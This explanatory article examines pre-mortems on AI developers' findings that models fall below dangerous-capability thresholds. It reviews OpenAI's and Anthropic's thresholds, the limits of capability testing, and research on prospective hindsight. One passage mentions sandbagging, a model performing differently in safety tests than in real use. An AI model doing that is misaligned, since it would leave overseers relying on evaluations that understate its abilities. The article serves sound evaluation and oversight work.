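# Pre-mortems on findings that an AI model is below a dangerous-capability threshold

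## What does a pre-mortem ask about a below-threshold determination?

In a pre-mortem, an organiser asks people to suppose that a plan or judgement has failed, although nothing has yet gone wrong, and to explain why. Project teams hold pre-mortems on plans they are about to carry out. A pre-mortem on a below-threshold determination examines an AI developer's judgement that a model is too weak to give a certain kind of serious help to someone who wants to cause mass harm. Developers make this judgement about many of their major models. A developer that gets it wrong may release the model without protections it needed, and may discover the mistake only when harm occurs.

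Developers usually make the judgement under a published safety policy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer makes a below-threshold determination, or "determination" for short, when it tests a model and records that the model does not reach a given threshold.

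OpenAI made a below-threshold determination in July 2026 about GPT-5.6 Sol, then its new flagship model. The company grades dangerous cybersecurity ability at two levels, High and Critical, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, rates Sol High but not Critical. Sol fell short of Critical because, in testing, it could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a way in) but could not carry out an attack on a well-protected target from start to finish on its own. OpenAI reported that Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit in tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, but did not by itself assemble a complete working exploit "under the conditions tested". OpenAI added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

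### The wording of the thresholds

The meaning of the finding on Sol depends heavily on how the threshold is defined. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes this level as the ability to develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

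A model reaches Critical if, with tools and without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and execute a novel attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High ability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical ability could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

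The two levels also differ in when they require strong safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The finding that Sol was below Critical therefore let OpenAI continue without first specifying those safeguards. The framework's wording may change, since OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still used both levels in November, in an assessment of its GPT-6.2 models that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

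Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons specify who a model could help as well as what it can do. They appear in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy's web page, last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), still lists that version as current. The threshold for non-novel weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

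The threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic reworded in May 2026, covers AI systems that can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team could do everything from design to deployment without recruiting one of the small number of world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes, and "a small number" means something like hundreds. The footnotes also limit the weapons to those that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.

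Each of these wordings rests on a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Its attacker profile describes the skills, money, time and tools of the person or group misusing the model. Anthropic includes attacker profiles in its two thresholds, but OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds describe only what the model can do, so someone made the assumptions about attackers earlier, when deciding which abilities would be dangerous in whose hands.

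Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they have. Developers measure it against a baseline set in the past. For its High threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's suggested baseline for its novel-weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model can therefore cross the threshold even if it adds little to what its predecessors offered.

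### From test scores to "below threshold"

A determination is the end of a chain of inferences, and the test scores are only its beginning.

1. Testers give the model tasks and record how it does. Sol found flaws in browser code and did not produce a complete exploit.
2. From the scores, the developer infers the model's real ability, meaning the most that it could do in anyone's hands. This depends on elicitation: the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared state an intention to elicit full ability.
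3. From the model's ability, the developer infers what a given attacker could do with it. A model that writes excellent laboratory advice may still leave a beginner stuck at the bench, and a model that fails at one stage of an attack may be enough for a professional who can manage that stage alone.
4. The developer compares the result with the wording of the threshold and records that the model falls short.

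A test can show that a model has an ability more conclusively than it can show that the model lacks it. A model that breaks into a hardened system during a test has the ability to do so, but if it fails, the testers know only that it failed with those tools, prompts and time limits. More failures under more varied conditions make it more likely that the model lacks the ability, but they never prove it. Testers also cannot assume that the model was trying. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging, where a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use, as a risk still under study. It proposes either using elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or making a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

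For this reason a determination is a judgement, and developers have become more open about that. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between the model and the threshold, because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to set the margin's size. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded in the same notice that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

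Four weeks after the Sol determination, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an upcoming model, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra and Sol are different models, so this did not refute the determination about Sol, but it does mean that OpenAI's confidence about the Critical level in cybersecurity lasted for about one model generation.

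In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biology and chemistry, so it was still making a determination that the models were below the Critical threshold for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating there, but he was not confident that they didn't.

### Safe because too weak

The reasoning behind a below-threshold determination is called an "inability argument" in the literature on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have long written them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch one for an AI model, arguing that the risk is acceptable because the system lacks the ability to do serious harm, even if it were to try. For illustration,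 they treat the risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance that the system causes an event with at least a thousand deaths is one in ten million or more. They then divide the inability claim into a set of red lines and give the kinds of evidence that would show the system has crossed none of them. The sketch allows a margin for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

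The main alternative is to argue that safeguards hold. Developers often need both arguments for the same model. Sol was High in cybersecurity, so the case for releasing it rested on training, classifiers that can stop unsafe answers as the model generates them, and monitoring across conversations, while the case for not treating it as Critical rested on what it could not do. A year earlier, OpenAI had relied almost entirely on what its models could not do, writing in its framework that until then "our models' own limitations" had made it confident that its models were safe to deploy.

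A model's inability to do something dangerous is attractive to rely on because, if it is real, an attacker who gets past every safeguard or steals the model still doesn't gain the capability the developer feared. But a developer who believes the model lacks that capability has little reason to build other protections against the danger, so if the belief is wrong, there may be no protection designed for it.

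Developers seldom spell out the step that follows the four in the chain, from "below the threshold" to "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues argue that to show a model is safe, a developer must do more than show that it followed its own policy. It must also justify its choice of thresholds and explain why models below them are safe to deploy in the way it has chosen. If nobody has done this, even an accurate determination can give false comfort.

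### The question and its neighbours

An organiser might ask participants to imagine that it is July 2027 and that, over the past year, attackers have used GPT-5.6 Sol to severely damage critical computer systems. OpenAI had recorded that Sol was below the Critical threshold. Participants would then explain how the harm happened and what was wrong with that judgement.

In a pre-mortem, the organiser gives the challengers a stipulation, a sentence that tells them what harm to assume has happened. Each challenger responds with a failure story, a causal account of how the harm came about despite the determination. Psychologists call explaining a future event as if it had already happened "prospective hindsight", and have run experiments on whether it yields better reasons. The stipulation is not evidence that the harm is likely, because the organiser made it up. Any value the exercise has must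 come from the failure stories, which may give the developer grounds for a reassessment, in which it reopens the determination to confirm, narrow or reverse it.

Red-teaming is easy to confuse with a pre-mortem, but a red team attacks the model, while challengers in a pre-mortem examine the argument about it and need not touch the model at all. To red-team GPT-5.6, human experts and outside testers looked for gaps in the safeguards, and OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on AI chips) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Red-teaming produces observations of how the model and its protections behave. A pre-mortem produces hypotheses, some of which a red team could then test. Challengers can also question assumptions that a red team usually accepts. For example, if the brief assumes a lone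 amateur, a red team imitating one will not discover that the danger lay with a professional crew.

A post-mortem starts from a real event, so investigators have logs, victims and perhaps suspects. With luck, they can establish which model the attackers used and how much it helped. Challengers in a pre-mortem have no such evidence because the harm is only assumed, and several of them may explain it in incompatible ways. But the developer still has time to run another test, change a threshold or hold back a release.

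### How the harm and the determination can be related

The harm imagined in a pre-mortem could occur even if the determination was true. In the simplest case, though, the determination was false, and the model was above the threshold all along. Suppose Sol could have built complete exploits for many hardened systems without human help, given better tools or a far larger computing budget than the testers provided. Then OpenAI misjudged the model, and the error lies somewhere between the test scores and the comparison with the threshold.

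Another possibility is that the model was below the threshold, but the threshold or the scope of the assessment missed the harm. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns events on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. If a model helped a team develop a new weapon that killed several thousand people but could never have killed millions, a determination that the model was below that threshold could still be true. The threshold for non-novel weapons, judging by its title, would not cover the case either. Better tests would not have helped, because the developer tested the right model against a threshold that did not cover this harm.

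The harm may also be unrelated to the ability that the developer assessed. Attackers may have used another company's model. Or they may have got past a safeguard and used an ability that the developer had already acknowledged, in which case the finding about the higher level still stands. This question of attribution comes up immediately in real incidents. When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, it added that Astra had played no part in the exploitation of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

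Organisers focus the exercise on failure stories in which the model was above the threshold, or in which the threshold or scope missed the harm. A story about a broken safeguard may be true and urgent, but it belongs with the people who maintain the safeguards, because it doesn't affect the claim that the model lacks the capability.

Some stories may involve a flaw in the threshold as well as a failed safeguard. For example, skilled criminals might defeat Sol's safeguards, take from it the pieces of exploits that OpenAI's tests showed it could find, and join the pieces themselves. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a model that works without human intervention or from a high-level goal alone, so it doesn't cover people and a model doing together what neither could do separately. A challenger can ask whether a threshold that covered this would have led OpenAI to do something different before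 the harm. If so, the story is about the threshold as well as the safeguard.

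## Does supposing that a failure has happened produce better reasons?

Experiments give fairly good evidence that people who suppose a plan has failed become less confident in it, and some evidence that they list more reasons for the failure. It is much less certain that the reasons are better, and the main evidence is one experiment with managers and engineers. The existing experiments concern plans, predictions and everyday events, and none has yet dealt with a finding about an AI model.

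### Where the 30 per cent comes from

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem and described it to business readers in a short magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). He cited one study in support of the method, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

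According to *The premortem*, Collins's review of the evidence on the technique, Mitchell and her colleagues found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. They did not assess the quality of the reasons. So a person who would have listed ten reasons for a failure might list thirteen, and the extra three could be shrewd, far-fetched or rewordings of the first ten. By using the word "correctly", Klein treats this count as a measure of accuracy. It is hard to see how anyone could measure accuracy for an imagined event, which has no true cause to compare the reasons with.

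Klein's version has spread. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for people who build machine-learning systems, repeats the 30% and keeps the word "correctly". EFCOG, a group of contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy, departed further from the original in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), which says that studies had shown an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it cited the figure to show that its pre-mortem finds the true weaknesses in a determination.

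Telling people that a project has failed, instead of asking how it might fail, puts the failure in the past and also makes it certain. Either change could produce the extra reasons. Mitchell and her colleagues varied tense and certainty separately. In their first experiment, tense made little difference, but certainty had a strong effect. People wrote longer explanations for events they took as certain, and a larger share of their reasons were specific events. If that holds for pre-mortems, an organiser need not work hard to make challengers feel that they are living in 2028, but should tell them plainly that the harm occurred.

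Tense may still affect which causes people think of. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, participants imagined themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. The paper concludes that changing the time affects whether people name stable causes or temporary ones. In a story about a determination, a stable cause might be an ability the model always had, and a temporary one might be a software fault on the day of the test. These call for different responses, so an organiser who gets only one kind might try setting the imagined failure at a different time.

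### Lower confidence in the plan

Klein also tested the full technique in a controlled experiment with Elizabeth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins. Their abstract appears in ISCRAM's *Book of Abstracts* from a 2010 conference on information systems for crisis management. They asked 178 people, university students according to Collins, to evaluate a plan for handling an H1N1 flu epidemic at a university. Participants did a pre-mortem, wrote a critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or served as a baseline group. They rated their confidence in the plan several times. The pre-mortem and both kinds of list lowered confidence more than the baseline condition did. The pre-mortem lowered it most, and Collins puts its effect at about twice that of either kind of list.

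The comparison with the cons-only group is the most informative because both groups looked for faults, but only the pre-mortem group assumed the failure had happened. The difference between their results is therefore some evidence that this assumption adds something to an ordinary request for criticism.

When participants then proposed solutions, confidence rose again, and Collins reports that it rose most in the pre-mortem group. That may be only because it had fallen furthest there. But participants may also have felt that they had dealt with each problem once they had written an answer beside it. A developer's staff could likewise leave a pre-mortem with a list of answered objections and more confidence in the determination than those answers justify.

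Veinott later tested whether people must imagine failure, or whether imagining success works as well. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a message from a university's IT department about a possible security breach. Students had five days to change their email passwords or they would lose access to the network. One group supposed that this plan had failed completely, another supposed that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in either of the others (p = 0.024, effect size 0.81 standard deviations). Ratings of how well people understood the plan followed a similar pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant.

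Together with the epidemic study, this suggests that the fall in confidence requires people both to think about failure and to assume it has happened. The pre-mortem lowered confidence more than listing cons without assuming failure, and more than imagining that the plan had succeeded. But this inference combines two experiments with different plans and participants, and one of them was small.

In a second experiment, Keysor and colleagues compared students who did a pre-mortem alone with students who did one in groups, 43 people in all. They expected the groups to lose more confidence, because group members hear one another's reasons, but found no significant difference in confidence (p = 0.772) or understanding (p = 0.124). They took this as a sign that working in groups did no harm, which matters because groups that brainstorm together tend to produce fewer distinct ideas than the same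 people working alone. But with about twenty people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, so it doesn't settle whether a developer should consult its challengers together or separately.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident. Neither team could check that, because nobody carried out the epidemic plan or counted how many students changed their passwords. A pre-mortem that made people doubt a sound plan would have produced the same result on these measures.

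### Risks that a panel judged to be good

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closest to measuring whether a pre-mortem produces better reasons. In a 2016 study that Collins describes in detail, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then received the same plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had relied on a contact fuse, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. Senior faculty members, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each recommended change for creativity and usefulness. An item counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 on both scales.

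The plan came from a real project, and the researchers knew which serious risks the real planners had missed. The panel could therefore check whether any team had named one of these "black swans", the researchers' term for hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic events. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks, proposed more effective changes and did better at naming the black swans. No other experiment here compares reasons from a pre-mortem with what went wrong in a real project.

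The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes 17 to 25 teams, all on one scenario. An unusual team or a scenario that happened to suit the technique could have affected the results considerably. According to the abstract of Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the pre-mortem was superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that other tests showed no clear advantage. The scoring also rewarded creativity, so a dull reason that turned out to be true might not have counted as a quality risk. Many of the most likely reasons for a wrong determination are dull, such as testers giving the model too little time on each task.

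The pre-mortem teams may also have differed in how they collected reasons. In Klein's procedure, people write down their reasons in silence before sharing them one at a time, while in ordinary brainstorming the most talkative members often set the direction. If the teams worked in these usual ways, some or all of the advantage could have come from the silent writing, which a developer could use without asking anyone to suppose a disaster. Gallop and colleagues credited the technique with drawing out differing perspectives and counteracting "deliberate ignorance", an explanation that concerns group behaviour as much as imagination.

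*Premortem light* reports a test of a shortened pre-mortem on teams of army cadets working through a timed course of challenges. Each team used the pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half, so the researchers could compare each team with itself. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. The errors are useful evidence because they happened while the teams carried out their plans and don't depend on anyone's opinion of those plans. However, the cadets saw within minutes whether a plan worked, while a developer may wait years to learn whether a determination was right, or may never learn.

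### Records from working teams

The largest record of pre-mortems outside the laboratory comes from the Savannah River nuclear site in the United States. EFCOG analysed 39 pre-mortems held there over almost eight years. Teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per pre-mortem, in sessions of about three hours. On projects that went on to a full risk register, teams later reviewed the work activity by activity for risks they had missed. Of the 425 risks that ended up in the registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortems.

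The contractors concluded that the pre-mortem finds risks far more efficiently than other techniques. Their data can't support that comparison because the pre-mortem always came first, which left the later review with the risks that were harder to find. The number of risks the pre-mortems missed, 112, may be more useful. The contractors judged that the mix of severe, moderate and low risks was much the same among the missed risks as among those the pre-mortems found, so the pre-mortems did not miss only trivial ones. The contractors did not check which of the 425 risks later caused trouble.

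Other teams have found the same incompleteness. Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, describe two pre-mortems that their own six-person team held in 2022 on a tablet-based tutoring service for people with little computer experience. In about an hour and a half, the team listed 17 ways a tutoring session could fail and 13 ways lending out the device could fail. They proposed 33 solutions, 15 of which no member had thought of before. Bettin and colleagues nonetheless warn that the method does not guarantee completeness, and that high-hazard work should use it alongside more systematic methods, not in place of them. A determination about mass harm is high-hazard work, so a developer could not treat a short list of failure stories as a sign that few problems exist.

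A long list of reasons doesn't guarantee action either. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through year-long projects. Each team held a pre-mortem early on, and on average the teams found 17.8 separate reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but few teams then cut the complexity. The study had no comparison group without a pre-mortem, but it shows that people can name a cause of failure, write down a remedy and then change little.

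Klein defends the method mainly because it makes people more candid. He argues that people often know what is wrong with a plan but keep quiet because criticism looks disloyal. Once the leader asks everyone to suppose that the project has failed, pointing out a flaw becomes part of the task. In one of his examples, a team was supplying algorithms to military air-campaign planners, and one member had said nothing throughout a long kickoff meeting. In the pre-mortem, this person pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. It then emerged that the developers had already built a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

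If pre-mortems work by removing the fear of criticising, experiments on students could understate their value, because a student who criticises a password policy has nothing to fear. An evaluator at an AI company who doubts a determination may be holding up a major release and contradicting senior colleagues. An outside challenger without those fears would also gain less from supposing a failure. But Klein's evidence for this explanation is a handful of success stories about a method he devised himself.

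### Blaming causes outside one's control

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total, that tested for harmful side effects of pre-mortems. Participants predicted basketball playoff results (937 people), made fantasy football predictions (708), set themselves a health goal (615) or tried to solve anagrams (85, in the pilot). Some imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others imagined success, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise. Participants then had a chance to act, for example by doing more research or revising their prediction.

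People who did the pre-mortem were less overconfident, especially compared with those who imagined success. But more of their reasons were outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and fewer concerned their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving attribution bias, and the pre-mortem made it worse. People who did the pre-mortem were also no more likely to act to improve their results.

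In these studies, all the participants explained a failure of their own. Staff who tested a model and wrote the determination would be in the same position if they also served as challengers. They might prefer stories in which criminals invented an unforeseeable method, or another company's model did the real damage, to stories in which they gave up on a test too early. People who had no part in the determination have less to protect, although the studies did not test outsiders.

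An outside cause may be the real one. A basketball team may lose because its best player gets injured, and misuse of an AI model always involves outsiders who chose to cause harm. Gandhi and colleagues counted whether a cause lay within the person's control and did not judge whether it was likely. But a story that blames the failure entirely on a brilliant attacker gives a developer nothing to test. The organiser can ask what the assessment would have needed to include for the developer to foresee such an attacker.

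The lack of action is harder to interpret. Most participants were predicting sports results or setting personal goals, alone and through online research platforms, whereas a company has procedures for assigning someone to address a written objection. Still, this is a second finding, after the game developers who kept their complicated designs, against the assumption that people who imagine a failure will act on it.

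### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Older research complicates the findings about confidence. Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) gave people case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. People then rated the event they had explained as more likely, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical and that nobody knew what had become of the patient. Similarly, John Carroll (1978) found that before the 1976 US presidential election, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning.

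Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and proposed that people temporarily treat an outcome as true in order to explain or imagine it. They interpret the evidence as if the outcome were true and look for more evidence that fits, and they keep doing so after the task is over. Koehler noted that also explaining a competing outcome can weaken the effect.

Being told that something actually happened has a related effect. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, first published in 1975) reports experiments in which people were told how an episode had turned out and asked how likely that result had been. People judged an outcome more likely when told it had happened, whether or not that was true, and the report also changed which facts seemed relevant to them. Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies,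 lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect. These studies bear only indirectly on pre-mortems, because a challenger knows that the harm is made up. Ross and colleagues' hypothetical cases are much closer to a pre-mortem.

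The explanation effect could instead account for the results of the epidemic study. People who explain a plan's failure may come to think failure more likely just because they have explained it, so their confidence would fall whether their reasons were good or bad. The password experiment only partly fits this explanation. If explaining an outcome always made it seem more likely, students who imagined success should have become more confident than the control group, but the experiment found no significant difference between those two groups. With 53 people in three groups, though, it could easily have missed one.

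Imagining how a determination failed can make a challenger too confident that it is wrong. Suppose a challenger spends an afternoon working out how a gang used a model to shut down a power grid. By evening the story is detailed and coherent, and the challenger believes it more than in the morning, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. If a developer asked challengers before and after the exercise how likely the determination was to be wrong, the change in their answers would partly reflect this effect. Asking each challenger to also explain how the determination could have held for years might offset some of it. It is safer to judge the stories by whether they identify things people can check, and to have someone who did not write them estimate how likely the determination is to be wrong.

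### Attempts to check against what happened

Results have been disappointing on the separate question of whether thinking about bad outcomes makes people more accurate. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, compared sales forecasts collected from more than 6,000 US firms over five years with actual payment records. Firms could earn up to $400 for a forecast within 10% of the real figure, yet only 18% of forecasts came that close. In one of four randomised trials, some firms considered a range of scenarios before forecasting, an exercise modelled on the habits of unusually good forecasters. The exercise had no measurable effect on bias, excessive precision or accuracy.

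The owners considered several possible futures without supposing that one of them had happened, so this was not a pre-mortem, and they lacked the certainty that seems to matter in Mitchell's research. The trial still counts against the general idea that people forecast badly because they forget to consider extreme outcomes, since these owners did consider them and forecast no better.

Language models have shown a similar lack of improvement, which matters to any developer considering them as challengers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compares many ways of asking models for forecasts. A prompt that combined scenario analysis with a pre-mortem reduced the error score by 0.004, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.482). After the researchers corrected for the number of prompts tested, none made a significant difference in either direction.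 The result may not hold for today's models, which are considerably stronger. The error score also doesn't measure whether the pre-mortem produced good reasons, because a model could name a real danger and still give it the wrong probability.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) does examine reasons. It defines "cruxes" as the factual questions on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. The researchers asked models to name their cruxes in advance, had them make many separate forecasts, and compared each pair to see where the reasoning diverged. The questions covered 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus. For one game, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over matters such as whether a team had forced 23 turnovers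 in an earlier match. Overall, the cruxes that models named in advance matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would have.

A crux in this sense is a point on which a model's own forecasts diverge, and it need not be what decided the game. Reber and colleagues mention another test, CruxBench, that comes closer to checking reasons against events. It scores a model's proposed crux by how far a prediction market moves once the answer is known. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for a baseline that picked the moment at random. An AI challenger's list of reasons why a determination might fail could therefore have little to do with what the determination depends on. An organiser might learn more by having the model assess the same determination many times and looking at where the assessments differ.

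### From plans to determinations

Nearly all of this research deals with plans, whereas a determination is a finding about what a model can do. A team that imagines its project failed for lack of time can improve its plan by extending the schedule. When a challenger imagines that a model had a hidden ability, the model stays the same, and the developer has to find out whether the ability is there. Some of the benefit that researchers have measured, such as better recommendations for the torpedo or fewer errors on the cadets' course, comes from repairs that have no direct counterpart here, although a developer can still repair a badly worded threshold or a thin set of tests.

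Projects also fail often, while mass harm from an AI model judged to be below a threshold should be rare even if developers make many mistakes. Most failure stories about these findings will therefore describe events that never happen, including some stories that identify a real error in the assessment. Waiting to see which stories come true would be reckless, and it would also be a poor way to score them.

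Researchers could run a better experiment, modeled on the work of Gallop, Willy and Bischoff. They could collect old determinations that developers later reversed or outsiders showed to be wrong, mix in some that have held up, and give challengers only the documents that existed at the time. Half of the challengers would suppose that serious misuse had followed, and the other half would list the weaknesses they saw. Both groups would write silently for the same amount of time. Judges who did not know which instruction each person had received would then compare the reasons with the error that later came to light. The determinations that held up would show whether the supposition also leads people to invent faults in sound work. The main obstacle is that expert challengers may remember how the cases ended.

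In the meantime, a developer can record whether each failure story led to a new test and whether that test changed the result. A hundred stories that never led to a changed result would be weak evidence that the exercise is useful, even if they contained many reasons and worried the people who wrote them.

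## How is the exercise run on a capability determination?

Klein's own procedure takes about an hour and assumes a team that already knows its plan. *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout that summarises a few pages of his 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, gives these steps:

1. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has ended in a complete and embarrassing disaster. The ball is too cheap to show why.
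2. Everyone spends three minutes alone, writing down all the reasons they can think of.
3. Each person reads out one reason at a time, and the turns continue round the room until nobody has any left. A facilitator writes them all on a whiteboard.
4. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and arranges another meeting for the rest.
5. Every three or four months, the team reads the list again and looks for signs of trouble.

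The details of the procedure vary. In his 2007 article, Klein has the project manager read first. McDermott (2023) describes how the US research organisation MITRE uses the pre-mortem. Participants there have two minutes to write, are asked for answers more specific than "budget, time, or management", and may give only reasons that nobody else has given.

A pre-mortem on a capability determination has to happen before the finding is final, because it is pointless unless it can change the finding. Koller and Lovallo describe a business pre-mortem that a team holds after deciding to go ahead, to reduce the risks and not to change the decision. Intelligence analysts, who also produce findings, hold theirs earlier. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a collection of extracts from a handbook by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, recommends doing it when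 a group has reached its conclusion but has not begun serious drafting. For an AI developer, that would be after the evaluators have a provisional finding and before anyone announces a release date that depends on it.

### From a plan to a determination

The organiser starts by copying the exact wording of the determination, the threshold and the evidence into a file, and nobody may change them until the exercise is over. Otherwise someone can dismiss an awkward failure story by saying that the determination meant something else. The file should also list the model version, the testers' tools and computing budget, and the attacker profile.

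The organiser then breaks the argument into numbered premises, each a sentence that could be false. Some may not appear in the developer's documents, such as "the testers brought out the model's full ability". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) would add what *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* calls "felicitous falsehoods", meaning simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough for the decision. A trial in which paid volunteers stand in for people who want to cause harm depends on such a simplification, and challengers may reasonably ask whether it is true enough.

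After reading out the stipulation, the organiser has the challengers write alone, as Klein does. Klein's three minutes is too short, though, because a failure story is a chain of events and the challengers may never have seen the file. They probably need the file a day ahead and at least half an hour to write. They should preferably come from outside the team that did the testing, because people tend to blame their own failures on outside causes.

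The organiser collects the written stories before anyone speaks, and then each challenger reads one aloud. Others may ask what a story means but may not argue that it is unlikely, since arguing at this stage mostly leads people to withhold stories they expect others to dismiss. McDermott's rule of accepting only new answers keeps a short meeting moving, but here it would hide how many challengers gave the same answer. If five of eight challengers separately blame the same premise, the developer should know that, even if the five think alike because they trained in the same field.

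Each challenger then names the premise on the list that their story makes false. If none fits, either the organiser left a premise off the list or the story is about something else, such as a broken safeguard.

In the last step, which has no counterpart in Klein's procedure, the challenger names an observation for each story that would turn out differently if a rival story were true. Suppose that in one story the model was always good enough to help a beginner, and in another it became good enough only with better tools. Beginners with the improved tools should succeed in both stories, so testing them wouldn't show which is true. The challenger could instead propose testing beginners with the original tools, who should succeed only if the first story is true.

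### How the stipulation steers the answers

Challengers take everything in the stipulation as given. If the organiser writes that "a chemistry student working alone" used the model, nobody will suggest that the attackers were a team of professionals. If the attacker profile is one of the premises, the stipulation should leave the attacker out.

Some official scenarios are extremely specific. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that the US terrorism insurance programme sent to insurers, asking each to estimate its losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the hour and wind direction given. This suits insurers, who all need to price the same event and don't need to know how the bombers got that far. Participants in a pre-mortem have to explain how the attackers reached that point.

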